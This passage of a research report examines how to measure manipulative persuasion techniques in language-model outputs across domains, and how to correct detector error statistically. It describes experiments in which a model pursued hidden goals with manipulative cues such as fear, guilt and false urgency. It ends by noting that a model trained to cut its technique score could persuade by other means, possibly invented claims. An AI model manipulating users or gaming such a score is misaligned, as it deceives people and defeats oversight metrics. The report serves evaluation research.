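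The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups. In each domain, they randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions. In the first, the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. In the second, it had a hidden goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, but no instruction to use cues. In the third, participants read a set of cards instead of talking to the model.

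The cards were one-sided too. For example, someone in the health study might see three good reviews of one supplement and three bad reviews of the other. The results therefore measure how much more the model persuaded people than another persuasive message did, not how much it persuaded them in total.

The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if a participant crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or cards favoured. Participants who started on that side, or exactly at 50, could only have their belief counted as "strengthened", which required moving at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. Someone who started at 60, for example, would have to reach 80.

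The table gives the odds ratios from the study's appendix, with 95% confidence intervals. A value above 1 means the outcome was more likely after a conversation with the model than after the cards.

| Domain | Told to use cues? | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Petition or request for advice | Committing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
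| | No | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Yes | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| | No | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Yes | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| | No | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

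The model's advantage over the cards was generally largest in finance and smallest in health. In health, the model strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did when it was not instructed to use cues. The differences in belief change between finance and health are far too large to be due to chance.

The cards worked much better in some domains than in others, so these results don't all mean that people were easier to persuade about money. The next table shows the share of participants whose beliefs changed, calculated from the study's counts.

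| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strengthened belief** | | | |
| Cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| Model not told to use cues | 55% | 42% | 50% |
| Model told to use cues | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| **Flipped belief** | | | |
| Cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| Model not told to use cues | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| Model told to use cues | 49% | 65% | 55% |

When told to use cues, the model strengthened beliefs more often in health than in finance. But its odds ratio relative to the cards was much higher in finance, because the finance cards strengthened so few beliefs. The model flipped beliefs more often in finance than in health, and its odds ratio for flipped beliefs was also higher in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have appealed to people because they looked like reviews from a focus group, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views. An additional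 control group that saw neither the cards nor the model would have shown how much each message moved people.

The model may also have behaved differently in each domain. Without instructions to use cues, its score for being knowledgeable was 2.78 out of 5 in health, against 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in public policy. Participants also found it more repetitive in health. The researchers suspect that its safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. If so, part of the gap between domains comes from differences in what the model wrote, rather than in how people responded to the same kind of message.

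### More cues, similar outcomes

In public policy, the researchers also had a language model judge every reply for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- "othering and maligning" (blaming or running down an out-group)
- doubt about the user's environment, such as the news media or other people
- doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
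- false urgency or scarcity

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Predicting persuasion from cue rate would have led to a much larger gap than the experiment found.

A small benefit from the cues is still quite possible. Beliefs flipped in 49% of eligible participants with the instruction and 46% without it, and the 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to +10 percentage points. The other three outcomes were also at least as common with the instruction.

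The contrast between the conditions was also weaker than the two rates suggest, because each conversation had at least five replies. If cues occurred independently in each reply, 84% of participants in the instructed condition and 37% in the other condition would have encountered at least one cue within five replies. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

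The two prompts may also have changed more than the cues. A reply devoted to making someone feel guilty has less room for evidence, so the cue could make the reply more persuasive while the missing evidence makes it less so, and the two effects could cancel out.

In the other domains, the instruction did lead to significantly more strengthened beliefs in finance, and to more strengthened and more flipped beliefs in health. But how many cues the model used there is unknown, because Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in public policy, the only domain where they had validated the judge. In health, participants also rated the instructed model as more knowledgeable (3.32 compared with 2.78) and more helpful, so it may have persuaded more people by being a better conversation partner rather than by using more cues.

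Even in public policy, the cue counts are uncertain. The judge was right on 95% of the clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched non-expert annotators on only 57% of a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts then labelled a small number of the hard cases. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, and their agreement with the non-experts was slightly worse than chance.

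The rates also depend on whether the model is talking to a real person or a simulated user. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the user, the share of replies with a cue rose to 64.5% with the instruction and 22.3% without it. A developer who tested one model on simulated users and another on real people could mistake the effect of the simulated users for a difference between the models.

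### Cues with opposite signs

Akbulut and colleagues then checked which cues were associated with changes in belief and behaviour. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less successful, while othering and casting doubt on the user's environment were associated with more belief change. A simple count treats all four cues as signs of persuasive power, so a model that relied on fear and guilt could have the same total as one that relied on othering and doubt.

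These correlations are preliminary. The researchers tested several cues against four outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the significant results could be due to chance. They also revised the results after finding an error in their data filtering. Since they didn't assign individual cues at random, the model may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

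Fear appeals persuade on average in many health experiments, but Google DeepMind's result for fear was negative. This may be because the definitions differ. Google DeepMind's cue covers only dangers that the model exaggerates or invents, whereas a health campaign may describe a real one. People may also react differently to warnings about their own health than to warnings about public policy. The correlations come only from public policy, so they can't show whether fear would have correlated positively in the health conversations.

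### Countries and language groups

Differences between audiences could matter as much as differences between topics. Akbulut and colleagues found that results varied by country in every domain and for all four outcomes. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12.

In health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than participants from the other countries but were more likely to sign a petition, ask for advice or commit money. A developer who measured only beliefs would therefore rank the countries differently from one who measured actions.

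These comparisons pool the participants who talked to the model with those who read the cards. They show that people in some countries changed their answers or took action more readily, but not that the model's advantage over the cards varied by country. The policies also differed by country, and the funds offered in India were different, so nationality isn't the only possible cause of the differences.

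Chee and colleagues looked for cultural differences by comparing how often the seven strategies appeared among the most retweeted English, Turkish, Indonesian, Urdu and Arabic tweets they collected about the 2020 attacks in France. All the tweets concern the same events and come from the same platform, so topic and genre vary much less than in most comparisons.

Arabic tweets more often combined generalisations with religious sentiment to prompt action, or used assertions and fallacies to create fear. English and Urdu tweets more often appealed to religious authority or contrasted a side they praised with one they condemned. Appeals to historical grievances were less common in Turkish than in the other four languages, and appeals to social pressure and duty were about equally common in all five.

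The researchers interpret these differences as differences in "susceptibility", or how readily each group responds to a strategy. But a retweet doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because people often share what they already believe, and some share a post to criticise it.

The comparison includes only tweets from the top 5% by retweets, so it can't even show which strategies spread best. Suppose a strategy appears in 30% of the most shared Arabic tweets and 15% of the most shared Turkish ones. If it also appears in 30% and 15% of the tweets that hardly anyone shared, it gave no advantage in either language, and Arabic speakers just used it more. Coding a sample of less popular tweets in each language would separate how often people use a strategy from how widely tweets using it are shared.

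Other features of the data could also create differences. The team used language as a stand-in for location because only 23% of tweets had location data. Machine translation may have lost subtle techniques in the non-English tweets, and the data included 3,518 English tweets but only 403 Arabic ones.

### The same features on different debates

Larger collections of arguments allow a broader check of whether a feature's link with persuasion holds across settings. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, scored English texts on 15 rhetorical dimensions in three groups:

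- **Reason:** evidence, specificity, logic and cohesion, argumentation, and the opponent's view
- **Character:** authority and credibility, politeness, commitment, and style
- **Emotion:** sentiment, impact, engagement, reciprocity, scarcity and urgency, and propaganda

A program scores the dimensions by means of 55 smaller features, mostly by looking for words and phrases on fixed lists. For many features, the score is

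score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 words or punctuation marks. Two matches give a score of 0.63, and further matches add less and less. In a check with human readers, 86% of their judgements agreed with the program about which of two texts showed more of a dimension.

Gong and colleagues used the 55 features to predict success in four collections, each with its own definition of success. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer, estimated from the published scores.

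| Collection | What counts as success | Accuracy of the index | Accuracy of the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKP, pairs of debate arguments | Crowd workers find the argument more convincing | 78% | about 51% |
| IBM, pairs of short arguments | The argument has a higher quality rating | 59% | about 51% |
| CMV, replies on a Reddit forum | The original poster credits the reply with changing their view | 59% | about 52% |
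| Anthropic, arguments read in an experiment | The reader's attitude shifts by more than one point | 53% | about 67% |

The index did best on perceived persuasiveness and worst on the only collection that measured attitudes before and after reading. In that collection, 36% of the cases it labelled persuasive were persuasive, compared with about 33% of all cases. This task was harder because one person's change of attitude is hard to predict from any text. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that features which make an argument sound convincing also change minds.

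Few associations between technique and success held in all four collections. Engagement, which includes personal pronouns, direct address and rhetorical questions, was negatively linked to success in all four. Evidence was clearly positively linked to success in the UKP and CMV collections, but the link was weaker in the other two. Logic and cohesion was the strongest predictor in the UKP collection but was not clearly linked to success in the other three. Authority and credibility stood out only in Anthropic's experiment.

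The collections differ in audience, type of text and measure of success, so topic can't explain all of this. Comparing topics within the UKP collection avoids most of that problem, and the associations still changed. Evidence mattered most in the debate on banning plastic bottles. The association with impact, which means language about future gains or losses, changed sign between debates. A one-standard-deviation advantage in impact roughly doubled an argument's odds of winning in a debate on whether a bad father is better than none, but nearly halved them in a debate on whether William Farquhar should be honoured as the founder of Singapore.

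This makes sense, since future consequences matter to a child's upbringing but have little to do with who founded a city. With about 700 pairs per topic on average and 15 dimensions, some differences will still be due to chance.

The link between a technique and success also depended on which side an argument took. In the IBM collection, urgency and appeals to authority were positively associated with success in arguments for a proposal, while evidence counted for more in arguments against it. Even a score calibrated separately for each topic could therefore be wrong for one side.

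### One rhetorical element, twelve issues

The arguments in these collections already existed, so a feature may predict success because better writers use it. Blumenau and Lauderdale had more control because they prepared the arguments themselves, one for each of 14 rhetorical elements on each side of 12 UK policy issues, 336 in all. In June 2019, 3,317 people compared pairs of arguments on the same issue and chose the more persuasive.

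The researchers treated each argument's strength as the sum of three parts:

strength = baseline for that side of the issue + average for the element + remainder for that argument

The remainders varied much more than the averages for the 14 elements, so the elements did not work equally well everywhere. Appeals to authority were strongest on average, but some were among the weakest arguments in the experiment. Comparisons with other countries worked well for a sugar tax and badly for closing large shops on Boxing Day. An appeal to national greatness was fairly persuasive against fracking but not against expanding Heathrow Airport.

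Part of the remainder reflects how well the researchers or politicians wrote a particular argument. But when an element worked well on one side of an issue, it also tended to work well on the other, which suggests that some elements suit some issues, whichever side uses them. All 12 issues are about public policy, so a technique's effect can vary widely even within one domain.

The first experiment measured how persuasive people judged the arguments to be, so the researchers ran a second, with 6,600 new people, to test whether the arguments affected opinions. Each person read strong arguments for one side of an issue and weak ones for the other, then gave their own opinion. The effect was largest for the sugar tax, where support differed by 19 percentage points depending on which side had the strong arguments. Effects were larger on issues where the first experiment had found a bigger gap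 between strong and weak arguments, so perceived persuasiveness was a good guide to persuasive effect in this case. But Blumenau and Lauderdale conclude that an argument's rhetorical structure predicts its persuasiveness "only to a limited extent".

### How a positive average can hide reversals

Suppose a technique adds four points of persuasion in finance and two in public policy but subtracts three in health. Its average effect is +1 point, so a developer might give it a positive weight in every domain. Using the technique more in health would then raise the model's score while making the model less persuasive.

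*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) examined how common such reversals might be by reanalysing 30 meta-analyses, which covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two versions of a message that differed in one choice, such as whether to use a strong or a weak threat. The median of the 30 average effects was a correlation of only about 0.10, where 0 means that the two versions persuade equally well.

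A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know an average, and it narrows as they add studies. To find out what might happen in the next study, they need a prediction interval:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the uncertainty of the average, τ is how much the true effect varies from study to study, and t is a multiplier of about 2. More studies reduce SE but not τ, so the prediction interval stays wide if the true effect varies.

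| Choice | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rather than weak threat | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Intense rather than mild language | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| Humour rather than none | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.18 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| More rather than less evidence | 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.27 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

On average, strong threats persuade slightly better than weak ones. But if the true effects follow a bell curve, the prediction interval implies that strong threats would persuade less well than weak ones in roughly a third of new settings. For intense language, the choice closest to loaded language, the share would be more than 40%.

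Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 included both positive and negative effects. One exception was the interval for the amount of evidence, which fits the finding that information density is associated with persuasion. The other was the interval for a sales technique in which the speaker briefly confuses the listener and then restates the offer attractively.

These figures compare two versions of a message, so a small effect doesn't mean either version failed to persuade. They come mostly from messages that people wrote, not from conversations with a language model. But they are based on far more studies than any other evidence on whether a technique's effect carries over to new settings.

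Knowing more about the setting did little to help predict a technique's effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken repeated the analysis for particular kinds of message or audience, such as "that's not all" offers used only to sell products. The prediction interval still included both positive and negative effects in 90 of 93 cases that specified one message or audience condition, and in 211 of 214 that specified two. Most of the cases with two conditions came from two of the meta-analyses, so other combinations of conditions might help more. Still, a developer who measured a technique's average effect on health messages could not assume that the technique would make the next health message more persuasive.

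## How could technique scores be made comparable across domains?

A developer can make technique scores comparable across domains in two stages. The first is to ensure that a rate of 20% means the same amount of technique use in health as in news, which requires careful sampling and a lot of hand-labelling. The second is to run experiments with people to find out how those rates relate to changes of mind in each domain.

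The first stage has seven steps:

1. State the claim that the score should support.
2. Give the models matched prompts in every domain.
3. Keep the length and genre of the texts the same.
4. Label a random subset by hand in each domain.
5. Use those labels to correct the detector's errors.
6. Compare the corrected rates with those in human texts on the same topics.
7. Report a profile of separate techniques before any total.

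### Choosing the claim and the texts

How much of this work a developer needs to do depends on the claim they want to make. To show that model A uses more appeals to fear than model B in health advice, they need only health texts. To show that model A exceeds the human rate by more in health than in news, they need human texts from both domains. To show that model A will change more minds about health than about the news, they also need experiments. Writing the claim down first stops the developer from searching through 25 techniques and several domains for the comparison that looks best.

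Matched prompts differ only in their topic. For example, three prompts could each ask for 300 words to persuade an undecided adult, one to get a flu vaccination, one to move savings into an index fund and one to support a new bypass. Each domain needs many topics, ideally drawn at random from a longer list, because a single topic may not be typical of its domain. The prompts should also cover both sides of each question.

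Reporting the share of sentences with a technique doesn't fully remove the effect of length, because a long sentence has more room for a technique than a short one. Length can also affect how persuasive a text seems. In Gong and colleagues' analysis of debate arguments, length alone accounted for much of what the "style" dimension added to the predictions.

Refusals can undo the matching of prompts across domains. If a model declines a third of the health prompts, these are probably the most contentious ones, and the remaining texts will be milder than a full set would have been. A developer should report the refusals and compare models only on prompts that all of them answered.

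### Labelling a subset by hand

The hand-labelled sentences should be a random sample of the texts the developer wants to score, with a separate sample for each domain and each model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, explains that a convenience sample will give the wrong correction if it includes too little of the content on which the detector makes more errors.

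The annotators shouldn't know which model wrote a sentence or whether the detector marked it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), people checked an AI judge's decisions on whether recommended items were in a catalogue. The labelling form showed them the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this may have biased their answers towards it. Such a bias would make a judge or detector look more accurate than it is.

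Annotators should also judge the same unit of text that the developer counts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor customer conversations, warns against correcting a per-message rate with error rates measured on a different unit. The expert check by Jose and colleagues compared counts per article, so it can't be used to correct sentence-level results.

Any correction treats the hand labels as the truth. Annotators often disagree about techniques, so a "true rate" is the rate these annotators would have found if they had labeled every text. The same people should therefore label texts from every domain, in random order, so that a strict annotator doesn't make one domain appear to use fewer techniques than another.

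### Correcting the detector's errors

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of sentences with a technique that the detector marks. Specificity is the share of technique-free sentences that it leaves unmarked, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that uses both to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade text:

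true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The flagged rate is the share of all sentences that the detector marks. The numerator is the flagged rate minus the rate we would expect if no sentence contained the technique. The denominator is how much the flagged rate would rise if the true rate went from 0% to 100%.

Suppose a detector flags 24% of a model's sentences in both news and health, but is less accurate on health:

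| | News | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 24% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Corrected rate | 0.19 / 0.75 = 25.3% | 0.09 / 0.45 = 20% |
| Rate in human texts on the same topics | 25% | 10% |
| Odds ratio, model compared with people | 1.02 | 2.25 |

We can check the health figure by counting. Of 10,000 health sentences, 2,000 contain a technique, and the detector marks 1,200 of them. It also wrongly marks 15% of the other 8,000, which is another 1,200. In total it marks 2,400 sentences, or 24%, and half of those marks are wrong.

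In the raw scores, the model appears to behave the same way in both domains. After correction, it uses techniques less in health than in news. Compared with people writing on the same topics, however, it is typical in news, while in health its odds of using a technique are more than twice theirs. All three statements describe the same texts, so the developer needs to choose the claim first.

### How precise is the corrected rate?

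The corrected rate is uncertain because the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of hand labels. Lee and colleagues give its variance, the square of its standard error, as approximately

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + r² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate among n sentences, r is the corrected rate, and se and sp are sensitivity and specificity. The annotators found the technique in m₁ of the hand-labelled sentences and not in the other m₀.

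If the detector reads 10,000 sentences in each domain and annotators label 500, the 95% interval is about 25.3% ± 3.4 percentage points in news and 20% ± 7.8 points in health. The health interval is wider mainly because the developer divides by 0.45 instead of 0.75, which magnifies every error. Even if we knew the human rate exactly, the odds ratio of 2.25 could be from about 1.3 to 3.5.

The 500 hand labels alone would have given a health rate of 20% ± 3.5 points, so the developer would have done better to use only those labels than to correct the detector's other 10,000 decisions this way. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to make the corrected result more precise than human labels alone, although the stronger judges came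 close.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because sentences in one reply tend to resemble each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, allows for this by repeatedly resampling whole papers and drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity each time. A developer could do the same with whole replies.

### Prediction-powered inference

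Another method, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It measures how much the detector overcounts or undercounts in the hand-labelled sample and subtracts that amount from the flagged rate in the rest of the text:

rate = flagged rate in the other text − (flagged rate in the sample − hand-marked rate in the sample)

Suppose the detector in the health example flags 24% of the 500 labelled sentences and the annotators mark 20%. The detector overcounts by 4 percentage points, so the estimate is 24% − 4% = 20%.

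A refined version, PPI++, reduces the detector's influence when it is inaccurate:

rate = hand-marked rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the other text − flagged rate in the sample)

The developer chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If λ is 1, this is the ordinary version, and if it is 0, the estimate relies on the hand labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, provided that the labelled items are a random subset of the data. Their formulas give these 95% margins for the invented example:

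| Method | News | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | ± 3.8 points | ± 3.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 3.4 points | ± 7.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 2.7 points | ± 4.0 points |
| PPI++ | ± 2.5 points | ± 3.2 points |

PPI++ is therefore the better choice when there is a fresh random sample from every domain and model. In health, however, adding the detector makes the estimate only slightly more precise than using the hand labels alone.

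Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the developer reuses old labels. Suppose a second model uses techniques in 40% of its health sentences, and the detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before, flags 33%. Subtracting the 4-point correction calculated for the first model gives 29%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the true rate of 40%. Lee and colleagues showed this difference in simulations, where the Rogan-Gladen correction remained unbiased when the true rate changed, as long as the detector's error rates stayed the same.

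### When the corrections fail

Error rates often don't stay the same. If the developer had used the news error rates to correct the health texts, the health rate would have come out as 25.3% instead of 20%. The same mistake can reverse a comparison between models, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found with two language models that answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Another model, Mistral Large, graded the answers, and Fiedler compared several ways of correcting its grades:

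| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models with the same error rates made the result much worse than not correcting it. The judge's Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ identified the better model but greatly overstated its lead. Fiedler advises developers to report J for each model, and to weaken their claims when it is low or differs between models.

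A similar J doesn't guarantee a correct comparison either. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and their values of J didn't differ significantly. Correcting both models with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can also give negative rates, which are impossible. If the detector flagged only 12% of the health sentences, fewer than the 15% expected from false alarms alone, the corrected rate would be −6.7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity estimate for one catalogue was based on three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. A negative rate usually means the developer needs more labels, and reporting it as zero would hide that need.

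Rates for rare techniques are especially hard to correct. If 1% of sentences contain a straw man, a random sample of 500 will include only about five, which is too few to estimate the detector's sensitivity. If its specificity is about 0.95, an estimate from the 495 sentences without a straw man has a margin of error of about two percentage points, twice the rate the developer is trying to measure. Annotators could label extra sentences that the detector flagged, provided the developer weights them back to their true share of the text. Otherwise, it's better to report that the technique was too rare to measure.

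Finally, no formula can recover a rate from a detector that marks nothing. *Catching One in Five* describes a test in which the judge flagged no problems, so the Rogan-Gladen correction could not estimate the true rate. Prediction-powered inference would return the hand-marked rate, because the detector would add no information.

### Comparing models with people

The human texts should match the model's texts in topic, genre, length and purpose. A health charity's leaflet is a reasonable comparison for a model asked to write a health leaflet, but not for a chatbot answering a worried patient. A model might use more appeals to fear than doctors do but fewer than people who sell supplements, so the developer should name the comparison group in the claim. Texts from before late 2022 are safer to use, because people may have written later ones with a chatbot.

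The flagged rate for human texts needs its own correction. In the invented example, the detector would flag 19.5% of the human health sentences, although only 10% contain a technique. Comparing the model's flagged rate of 24% with this 19.5% would give an odds ratio of 1.30 instead of the true 2.25, because false alarms in both sets of texts make the two rates look more similar than they are.

Developers should report the difference in percentage points alongside the odds ratio. A rise from 0.1% to 1% has an odds ratio of about 10 but adds only nine sentences per thousand. The rise from 10% to 20% in the health example has a much smaller odds ratio but adds 100 per thousand.

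Jose and colleagues' study comes close to this design, because the models it tested wrote articles based on the main claims of human-written ones. When asked for neutral articles, all three models used less loaded language, name-calling and exaggeration than people did, but Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 used more flag-waving. The researchers didn't correct these counts for detector error, and their detector was prone to false alarms for flag-waving. If the flag-waving finding is right, a single total could make these two models look more restrained than people in every way.

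### A profile before a total

A useful profile has one line per technique, giving the corrected rate, its interval, the human rate, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity. It should also include the number of checkable claims and the share that are accurate, since the propaganda lists don't cover evidence. Akbulut and colleagues also argue for profiles of a model's manipulation rather than "uninterpretable singular numerical scores".

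A total score across techniques depends on how much weight each technique gets. Suppose model A uses loaded language in 20% of its sentences and appeals to fear in 2%, while model B uses loaded language in 8% and appeals to fear in 12%. With equal weights, A scores 22 and B scores 20. If appeals to fear count double, A scores 24 and B scores 32. A developer could ask experts to weight techniques by how objectionable they are, which would produce a score for manipulative style, but weights for persuasive effect have to come from experiments.

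### From technique rates to changes of mind

To estimate such weights, researchers could have people in several domains read texts with different technique rates, and measure how much their beliefs change compared with a control group. They could then fit a regression for each domain d:

belief change = a_d + b_d1 × T₁ + b_d2 × T₂ + … + error

T₁ and T₂ are the corrected rates of two techniques. The coefficient b_d1 is the additional change in belief in domain d for each percentage-point increase in T₁. The intercept, a_d, is the expected change in belief from a text with none of the techniques.

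Researchers should fit the regression without the number of checkable claims to learn whether technique rates alone predict persuasion, and again with it to learn whether the rates improve the prediction among texts with similar numbers of claims. Neither version shows that a technique caused the change unless the researchers varied the techniques at random.

Uncorrected rates could make the techniques seem to work differently in each domain. In the example above, each additional point in the true rate raises the flagged rate by 0.75 points in news but only 0.45 in health. Across large batches of text, the same relationship between technique use and persuasion would therefore look about 1.7 times as steep in health as in news.

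The number of texts matters as much as the number of readers. If 10,000 people read only two texts, researchers can't separate the effect of a technique from everything else that differs between the texts. Blumenau and Lauderdale avoided this problem by testing hundreds of arguments and analyzing the results with a multilevel model, which estimates how strength varies across arguments of the same type. This works even when each argument has too few readers to give a reliable result on its own.

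The researchers can then test whether the coefficients are the same in every domain. They fit one regression with shared coefficients and another with separate ones for each domain, and check whether the second fits significantly better. This tests whether equal scores predict equal effects, which a developer needs to know before replacing an experiment with a score. Measurement invariance is slightly different, because it concerns whether equally persuasive texts get equal scores.

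A non-significant result doesn't prove that the coefficients are equal. Suppose the coefficient is 0.10 in news and 0.02 in health, and the 95% interval for the difference is −0.02 to 0.18. The difference isn't significant, but it could be as large as 0.18. For two texts whose technique rates are 20 points apart, the predicted change of belief would then be off by 3.6 points. Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference they can tolerate, such as 0.03, and call the coefficients equal only if the whole interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03.

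The intercepts matter too. If each percentage point of technique rate adds 0.1 points of belief change in both domains, but the intercept is 3 in news and 0 in health, a text with a technique rate of 20% will change beliefs by 5 points in news and 2 in health.

### Predicting a new domain

The most demanding test is to fit the regression without one domain and then predict that domain's results. Suppose researchers fit it to news and finance and find that belief change, in points, equals 2 + 0.1 × the technique rate in percent. For health texts with a rate of 20%, they would predict a change of 4 points. If the actual change is 1.5 points, the prediction is 2.5 points too high.

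Researchers should compare this error with the error from a simpler prediction. If texts in news and finance changed beliefs by 3.5 points on average, predicting 3.5 for health would have been off by only 2 points, so using the technique rate would have made the prediction worse. They would repeat this comparison with each domain left out in turn. Three domains allow only three such tests, so they need more domains before they can say how well the score predicts belief change in a new one.

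Gong and colleagues held back a random 20% of the cases in each of their collections for testing, so a program could train on some arguments from a debate and be tested on others from the same debate. This is a much easier test than predicting persuasion on an entirely new subject, so their accuracy figures don't show how well the features would work on one.

Results from election advertising suggest that prediction would be difficult. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) coded features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of evidence in 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Features that predicted stronger effects in 2018 did not do so in 2020, even for the same types of non-presidential election. The country, medium and political side stayed the same, so moving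 from politics to health could change the results even more.

*A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* reports that its program for labelling rhetorical strategies generalises well across topics. If propaganda detectors generalised as well, the correction would need fewer hand labels, but researchers would still have to measure how the techniques affect readers in each domain.

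### How many people would this take?

To compare the average beliefs of two groups, the number of people in each group should be about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

SD is the standard deviation of people's answers. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a difference of 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, researchers need

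n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450 people per group.

Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,100 to 1,200 people per condition in each domain, which would be enough to detect a difference of about 3 points on a scale like this. If people are also asked for their opinions beforehand, and those answers have a correlation of 0.8 with their final ones, adjusting for them cuts the required sample from 2,450 people to about 880.

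Comparing domains takes more people. To detect that a technique adds 2 points more in finance than in health, researchers need a group with the technique and a group without it in each domain. Without the adjustment, each of the four groups needs about 4,900 people, or about 19,600 in total. Detecting a 1-point difference takes four times as many people.

Technique scores may have to predict small differences in persuasive effect. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the average advertisement in the 2018 elections shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the true effects. In the comparable 2020 elections, the figures were 1.2 and 0.5 points. A score that ranked such advertisements would have to predict differences of about a point or less.

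### Training a model to lower its score

A developer who has a technique score may want to train a model to lower it. Instructions alone may not achieve this. Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o a standing instruction to be factual and avoid propaganda, then asked it for propaganda. Their detector still classified 99% of the articles as propaganda. Fine-tuning worked much better for Llama 3.1, but the researchers trained the model on neutral articles instead of rewarding it for using few techniques, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the technique count became the training target.

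A model trained directly to lower its technique count could replace techniques with other ways of persuading. Suppose a chatbot changes beliefs by 8 points on average, and techniques account for 1.5 of them. Training removes the techniques, but the chatbot now makes ten more factual claims per conversation. If each claim adds 0.3 points, as the association in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments suggests, the total effect rises to 8 − 1.5 + 3 = 9.5 points. The association may overstate the effect of extra claims, but five claims at 0.3 points each would be enough to offset the loss. The chatbot would then be at least as persuasive as before, with a technique score close to zero.

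This may be good if the claims are accurate, but not if the chatbot invented them. The technique score would be the same in both cases.

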